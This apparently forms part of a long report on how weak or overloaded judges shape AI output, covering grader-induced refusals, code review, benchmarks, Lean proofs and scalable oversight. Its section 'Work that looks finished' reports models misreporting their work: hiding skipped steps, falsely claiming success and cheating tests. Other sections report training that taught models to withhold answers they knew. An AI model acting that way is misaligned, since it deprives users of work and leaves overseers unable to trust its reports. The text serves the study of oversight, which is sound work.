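| 4 | 85% | 41% |
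| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough for Llama to withhold most of the category. Strictness alone also did some damage, as the 31 percent in the top row shows. In a similar test with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama declined 5 percent when all 12 answers passed and 90 percent when none did.

If a judge is somewhat stricter about one kind of question, the policy may also stop answering that kind almost entirely while still answering the rest. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The Llama policies trained with this judge declined to answer 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day states.

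A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. At the strict setting, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 capitals, and the policies trained with it declined to name 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the unseen capitals they had known before. A more lenient vote might have done better, since at one looser setting it would have rejected only two of the 12 for one policy and four for the other. Yue and Vance did not train with that setting.

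The usual measures would not have revealed the problem, because policies trained with strict judges withheld about as many known answers overall (25.5 per hundred new questions) as policies trained with equally strict random rejections (26.6). Only a breakdown by kind of question showed the difference. Yue and Vance suggest also checking before training, by counting the answers of each kind that the untrained model gives consistently but the judge rejects.

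The effect extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained with strict judges declined to answer 83 percent of those that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42 percent for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3 percent for those trained with the answer key.

An answer key can do similar damage if it wrongly rejects correct answers. The key for the NQ-open dataset compared answers with short reference texts and rejected 37 to 39 percent of the correct ones. It did this across all kinds of questions, so the trained models became less likely to answer in general. Llama answered "I don't know" to 70 percent of new questions and scored lower than before training. Qwen gave that answer to every question in four of six runs.

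Both policies are small, and their answers were a few words long. Yue and Vance did not test whether the pattern also appears with essays or long programs. Three smaller policies showed the pattern more weakly, so it isn't simply a weakness of the smallest models.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Since the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

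Across two policies and three datasets, the majority method scored on average 0.2 points below training on the real answer key. The faulty key for NQ-open made this comparison easier for the majority method, which averaged 1.2 points below the answer key on the other two datasets. The policies also kept most of the former-state capitals they had known, declining only 9 percent (Qwen) and 11 percent (Llama).

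Most of that shortfall came from Qwen on the TriviaQA trivia questions, where the method scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the majority answer was right only 47 percent of the time, so the method rewarded guesses that should have earned nothing. Requiring 27 matching answers removed the shortfall in two runs, but choosing that number took a sample of questions with known answers.

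Better judges still helped somewhat. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored on average 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own majority answers, and those trained with a judge that could read the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. Both groups kept all the former-state capitals they had known.

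## Handing over larger tasks than anyone checks

Training affects how well a model does a task, but users decide how large the task is. *The LLM Peter Principle* describes how users of the coding tool Cursor came to hand over larger tasks. In mid-2024, they chose the files a model would need, gave it a few instructions and received edits. This worked so well that it soon seemed the model could choose the files too. Cursor then added an agent mode, in which the model searched the code, picked the files and ran commands. Cursor and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, now encourage users not to look at the code at all, and programmers have agents directing groups of other agents.

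A larger task requires the model to make more decisions, and any of them can go wrong. If a model makes each decision correctly 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it gets through 10 decisions without an error 90 percent of the time, but through 100 only 37 percent of the time. Real agents do better because they can often read an error message and try again, but that only helps with mistakes that produce some sign.

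How long the tasks get depends on how many failures the user notices. Suppose a user of this model keeps handing over longer tasks until fewer than 80 percent of them seem to succeed. A user who misses one failure in ten stops at about 25 decisions per task, when 78 percent of tasks actually succeed. A user who misses six in ten stops at about 69 decisions, when only half succeed. A user who misses eight in ten never stops, because the apparent success rate never falls below 80 percent.

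Longer tasks probably also make users miss more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which agents ask permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan.

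Users may also lose some of their ability to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't. These experiments are better evidence about people learning something new than about experts losing skills they already have.

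Taking work back from an agent can help. In *The LLM Peter Principle*, a programmer describes repeatedly returning to Cursor's older mode while agents were unreliable, until Cursor removed it. But the programmer also says agent mode now works extremely well, so a task too large for one model may suit a later one.

### Why firms keep imperfect AI in a job

The comparison with the Peter Principle is loose because an AI system has no career. An employee can hold only one post at a time and may resent a demotion, whereas a firm can keep one copy of a model on the job it does well, try another on a harder job, and withdraw the second copy without causing resentment.

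Firms have other reasons to leave AI in a job it does badly. A firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work may not want to admit a mistake and hire them back. A firm can also be right to keep using an agent that often fails, because the agent can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes one hour. If the check catches every failure, the person redoes half of the tasks, and the person's average time per task falls from eight hours to five.

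If the check misses half of the failures, the person redoes only a quarter of the tasks, and the average falls to three hours. The firm sees a larger saving, although a quarter of its finished work is now faulty. It could still withdraw the agent easily, but it has no reason to do so until the faults cause problems and somebody traces them to the agent.

### Work that looks finished

A user who can't inspect everything has to rely partly on the agent's own report. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished.

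In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous and able to handle interruptions. Asynchronous code can do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add interruption handling or do any testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script failed, but the model reported only that it had finished.

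In both cases, the model's answers confirmed the problem when Greenblatt asked about it directly. One question can therefore sometimes reveal a gap, but only if the user already suspects it. Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work, which helped, though the reviewers were sometimes misled too.

These problems appeared mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. On a few kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. It left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt thinks this was mainly because it could take in a million tokens at once instead of 200,000.

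Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning. If a grader overlooks a skipped step but marks down a visible failure, training rewards a model for skipping the difficult parts and not saying so. This explanation would fit the results when Wen and colleagues trained models on a flawed reward, but Greenblatt infers it from the models' behaviour. He also says he often could not tell whether a model lacked the right motivation or just the ability.

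His account describes one expert's heavy and unusual use. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on standard software. He gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these two. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

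The year runs until April 2027, and test results for later models don't settle the question. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic, in its system card (its published report on a model's testing), called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. The card also reported that the model cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

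A model can't honestly succeed at an impossible task, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. The tests also used different instructions and counted different things, so they don't show whether models are improving. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### Counting code and judging it

Companies can count what AI produces much more easily than they can judge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, starting in June 2025. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

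The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, while allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

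The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. The way the company reviewed code changed much more.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Together with the table, these figures imply that about four times as many pull requests as before received no written comment from a human reviewer.

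The steady revert rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer of its faults. But AI reviewers may have caught as much as the human reviewers they replaced, which would also keep the rate steady. He et al. warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

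Light review is also common in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for code written without AI.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code became finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, *commits* (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. The figure for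 releases leaves out any effect of fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work. For a simplified single stage in which the two matter equally, this gives

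output = ((X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If the code increases 2.8-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

A small rise in releases doesn't mean that the extra code is bad, because people may be checking it carefully before release or may be held up by work unrelated to quality. The number of new apps in app stores also grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

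The study's only evidence on quality is ratings and downloads, which are also forms of user approval. An app that never saves a usable backup could collect many good ratings before anyone needs one.

### Research by AI

AI companies are also handing over parts of AI research to AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

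Models have progressed furthest on research tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, and an update in November 2026 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

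METR also tested tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar gap in earlier work, where agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

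*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own report on the update, concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The longer a task is, the more it costs to have skilled people complete it for comparison. If the task has no checkable answer, somebody also has to judge the result.

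METR's staff could see that the proposed evaluations were not useful, so those failures did little damage. Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute are more worried about failures that researchers don't recognise. They consider a plan for automating *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Under this plan, AI agents help people assess whether the next, more capable agent is safe. If it seems safe, the new agent helps assess its successor, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

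Some alignment research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear answers. Others depend on judgements that experts can reasonably disagree about, such as whether a model that does well on an honesty test will be honest in real use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on some of these questions is systematically flawed, so training an agent to win researchers' approval won't reliably make its answers correct.

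Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if the studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption. AI agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are especially likely to make the same mistake.

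Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training agents on reviewers' judgements removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

This argument is about what could happen and includes no estimate of how often. Human researchers also share mistaken assumptions, and later experiments often expose them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment research may not get a safe second chance, because the evidence that exposes an error could be the behaviour of a dangerous system that developers have already released.

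Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to keep people from approving research they don't understand. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would have to understand each important part, though they would not have to explain more about what happens inside a model than the field already knows.

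If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors would not need to check everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

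1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they wrongly pass half of the work that should fail, the chance that 17 audits find a failure when a quarter of the work is bad drops from 99 to 90 percent.

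The audits would help most where people have stopped reading the work, as Selsam describes, and less where people understand the work but judge it wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Many of them could have explained the theory well enough to pass an audit.

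## Where output exceeds what the user could judge

Comprehension audits require people to understand a piece of work before they rely on it. Some work doesn't need an audit, because a mechanical check can show it is right even if nobody understands it. These cases are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that users' limits cap the quality of what they receive.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct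 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### How a computer checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from the axioms. Length and confident wording do not affect the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda, a kernel written independently of Lean's own, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

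A checker with no false positives makes even a very unreliable model useful, including to a user who can't judge proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. A judge who accepts every correct proof and 1 percent of wrong ones will accept about 11 of those attempts, and only one of the 11 will be correct. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof will accept only the correct one. In 3,000 attempts, the model has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof.

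Kernels can have bugs, however, and a model could in principle exploit one instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to, but built a checker called con-leche in response. The checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the Riemann proof.

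Another way to cheat would be to assume the result as an axiom. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked for this and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Until recently, people seldom had such checks because formal proofs took so long to write. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

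### What people still have to judge

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

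Someone would soon notice that mistake, since no proof of a false statement can pass. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Xena reports that OpenAI had published Lean code for 290 of its AI-written theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily think it did.

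For the Riemann proof, a person must read about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that, for any complex number s, if the zeta function ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts had examined this definition well before Alpöge's proof appeared, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

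Even this short statement had a gap in Loeffler's first version, which did not exclude s = 1. Two other mathematicians pointed this out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Somebody had to think of checking the value to learn that it isn't 0 and that the exclusion makes no difference.

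Other statements take much longer to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Another project proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, from AI-written definitions. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of those definitions. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the Xena post, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the groups they define.

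A correct proof may also fail to give mathematicians the understanding they want. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Its second draft had 265 pages and still relied on 13 unproved statements, although the Lean code proves everything it needs. On November 25, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a shorter version of the Lean proof, with about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. A checker can confirm that a shortened proof is still correct, but not that it is easier to understand.

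### Answers that are easy to test

Some answers are easy for a person to check directly. In July 2026, for example, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that had come from work with Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's models. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a map never merges points that are very close together, it never merges any points, so polynomials can undo it.

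The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, to these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A short calculus calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around a point, is −2 everywhere, so the map never merges nearby points.

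Finding the map was much harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that a determinant of this kind could have had about 1,300 unwanted terms, all of which had to cancel. A blind search was therefore very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the mathematics by computer almost at once, using a different proof system, Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

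Rebuilding the source code of an old video game is another task with an easy test. Hobbyists have used AI agents to do this from the finished program, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. Nobody has to write a specification because the original is the specification. However, a match would not show that the new code is readable, and the shop owner has no original stock program to compare with.

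### When tests are the judge

Most new software has to rely on tests, which can reject correct code or accept faulty code. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. A model read a description of a fault and changed the code, and hidden tests checked whether the change worked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those 138 tasks.

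In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. The audit covered tasks that had caused trouble, so its results don't apply to the other 362. But even if all of those were sound, 16 percent of the benchmark would still be faulty.

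Some models passed faulty tests because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release history. A higher score could therefore come from more memorization of the benchmark instead of better programming.

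OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that accept incomplete work. Human reviewers identified this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1 percent. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

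Code can also work and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR experiments in which models that did well on tests often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would not have merged. The FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure this difference. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

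*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, describes a harder version. Its criteria cover requirements that a good programmer would infer from the existing code, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted score. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent in a comparison Anthropic published in November 2026.

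A score of 49.1 percent means that at least 49.1 percent of the model's changes met every essential criterion, because no change can score more than full marks. The true share could be much higher, so the score should not be read as the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. Benchmarks that only run tests also use different tasks, so the difference between their scores and this one doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and being merged.

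Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole.

Good checks for software take a lot of work for each task, partly because they can rarely be reused. A proof checker can judge every theorem stated in its language, so the work of building it serves all of them. Similarly, a developer might spend 40 hours on criteria for comparing dozens of models, but a shop owner who wants one program would not spend that long on criteria for it.

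### Students that outperform their supervisor

A model can sometimes do better than its judge even when no automatic check exists. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of a future AI system. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, and measure its accuracy on new questions.
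2. Have the small model label more questions, mistakes included.
3. Train the large model on those labels. This model is the *student*.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* is then

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling comes from step 4. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 60 percent of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

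On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a far weaker supervisor, at the level of GPT-2. Recovery rose to nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers where they differed from the supervisor's labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation was least effective on the task closest to ordinary training on human approval, which was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

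The student can outperform its supervisor because its earlier training already provided much of the knowledge it needs, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Training a model on its own majority answer draws on existing knowledge in a similar way. Whether the student also learns the supervisor's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them.

Suppose a supervisor sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative and gets 10 percent wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't predict them from the reviews, and the rule that best fits the labels is the correct one. But if the supervisor mistakes every sarcastic review for praise, the rule that best fits the labels is to call a review positive whenever it sounds positive. The student may learn that rule even if it can recognize sarcasm. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying when some students became more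 accurate early in training and then less accurate as they fitted the supervisor's errors.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur made the connection exact in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Under certain conditions, they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement,

where all three are average squared differences, and disagreement is the difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no disagreement and so no guaranteed gain. The proof assumes that the student could represent the correct answers, that a blend of any two rules it could learn is also a rule it could learn, and that it has enough data to find the best fit. Large models in ordinary training need not meet these conditions,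 so disagreement alone is not proof of improvement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that student models gained more from supervisors whose knowledge differed from their own. It also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which could make future models less useful as each other's supervisors. In a severe case of copying, Yue and Vance's policies learned from a judge to withhold capitals they could have named.

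A student model may copy people more easily than it copies a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. Their experiments also needed correct answers to show that the student had improved. Without such answers, a supervisor who sees the student disagree has no direct way to tell whether it has corrected a mistake or made one. Debate and written critiques are attempts to help the supervisor decide.

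### Waiting for the result

Someone who can't judge a piece of work today may be able to see later whether it succeeded. A person who can't assess a bridge design can still see that the bridge has collapsed. Forecasts, too, can be scored once the outcome is known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90 percent has one of 0.25. Exaggerated confidence therefore makes the expected score worse, even if it would have impressed a reader.

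Developers can also train a model on outcomes, without anyone having to judge its reasoning. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, using questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, and its probabilities became much more reliable.

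Luck makes outcomes a slow way to compare forecasters, however. If one forecaster answers 60 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 55 percent correctly, the better one needs roughly 530 questions to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. That assumes the questions are unrelated and the forecasters' errors are independent. If many questions depend on the same election, for instance, it takes more. If the answers take a year to arrive, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

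A developer can avoid the wait by using questions about the past, but the model may have read the answers in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The developer can also reward an early sign of success, but this brings back the problem of relying on a proxy, as with the hearts on Meta's assistant.

Differences in the risk of rare failures take even longer to detect. A bridge with a one-in-1,000 chance of collapsing each year has a 97 percent chance of lasting 30 years, and a bridge ten times as dangerous still has a 74 percent chance. An owner who initially thinks a bridge is equally likely to be either kind should be only 57 percent confident that it is the safer kind after it has stood for 30 years. Building 100 bridges of each kind would make the difference obvious, but about 26 of the more dangerous ones would collapse within 30 years.

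Even with many results, a judge learns only about work that somebody chose to use. If a city rejects a good bridge design because its engineers misunderstand it, the bridge never gets built and the engineers never see that they were wrong. A developer could find such errors by testing some of the rejected work, which takes little effort for forecasts but is hard to justify for bridges.

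## Whether assistance can raise the judge's limit

Scalable oversight tries to make the judge better at evaluating work that can't be checked by a program or by its results in time, usually with help from other AI systems. Suppose an AI system writes a long report on whether a new model is safe to release. No program can grade the report, and the company has to decide whether to release the model before events show whether the report was right.

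Researchers can tell whether assistance improves people's judgment of a task only if someone can already judge that task well. They therefore test assistance by *sandwiching*, a method that Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2021. They choose a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and let the non-experts use an AI model. The assistance has worked if the non-experts' verdicts come close to the experts'. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

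An expert in such a test may just be someone who has read more than the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which the expert has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The judge reads a debate about a question on the story, and the debaters can quote passages from it. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

In an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Their less hopeful explanation for the improvement is that many people may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and copied the model when they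 couldn't.

A person and a model together can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody checks any answers. Suppose a person knows 40 percent of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55 percent. The model scores 70 percent on every kind of question. If the person uses the model only for the questions they can't answer, they score 82 percent. But if the model already knows everything the person knows, the pair scores only 70 percent, the same as the model alone. The advantage of working together should therefore shrink as models learn more.

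### Critique, decomposition and debate

A *critique* points the judge to a possible fault. A critic could tell the shop owner to enter sales at two tills at once, and the owner could try this without reading any code. A warning that the program "lacks transaction isolation" might describe the same fault but would be no use to the owner. So critique works only if the critic finds faults the judge would miss and the judge can tell whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics. It isn't obvious whether the difficulty of criticising answers or the skill of the critics will grow faster.

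*Decomposition* divides a hard question into easier ones. A judge who can't assess a whole safety report may be able to check whether each figure matches its source and each calculation is right. In *recursive reward modelling*, models trained on people's preferences help judge the work of more capable models, which can then help judge the next ones.

Decomposition assumes that the judge can answer nearly all the small questions and that the answers together settle the large one. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and the judge gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 33 percent. Dividing a question also doesn't help much if experts disagree about the parts.

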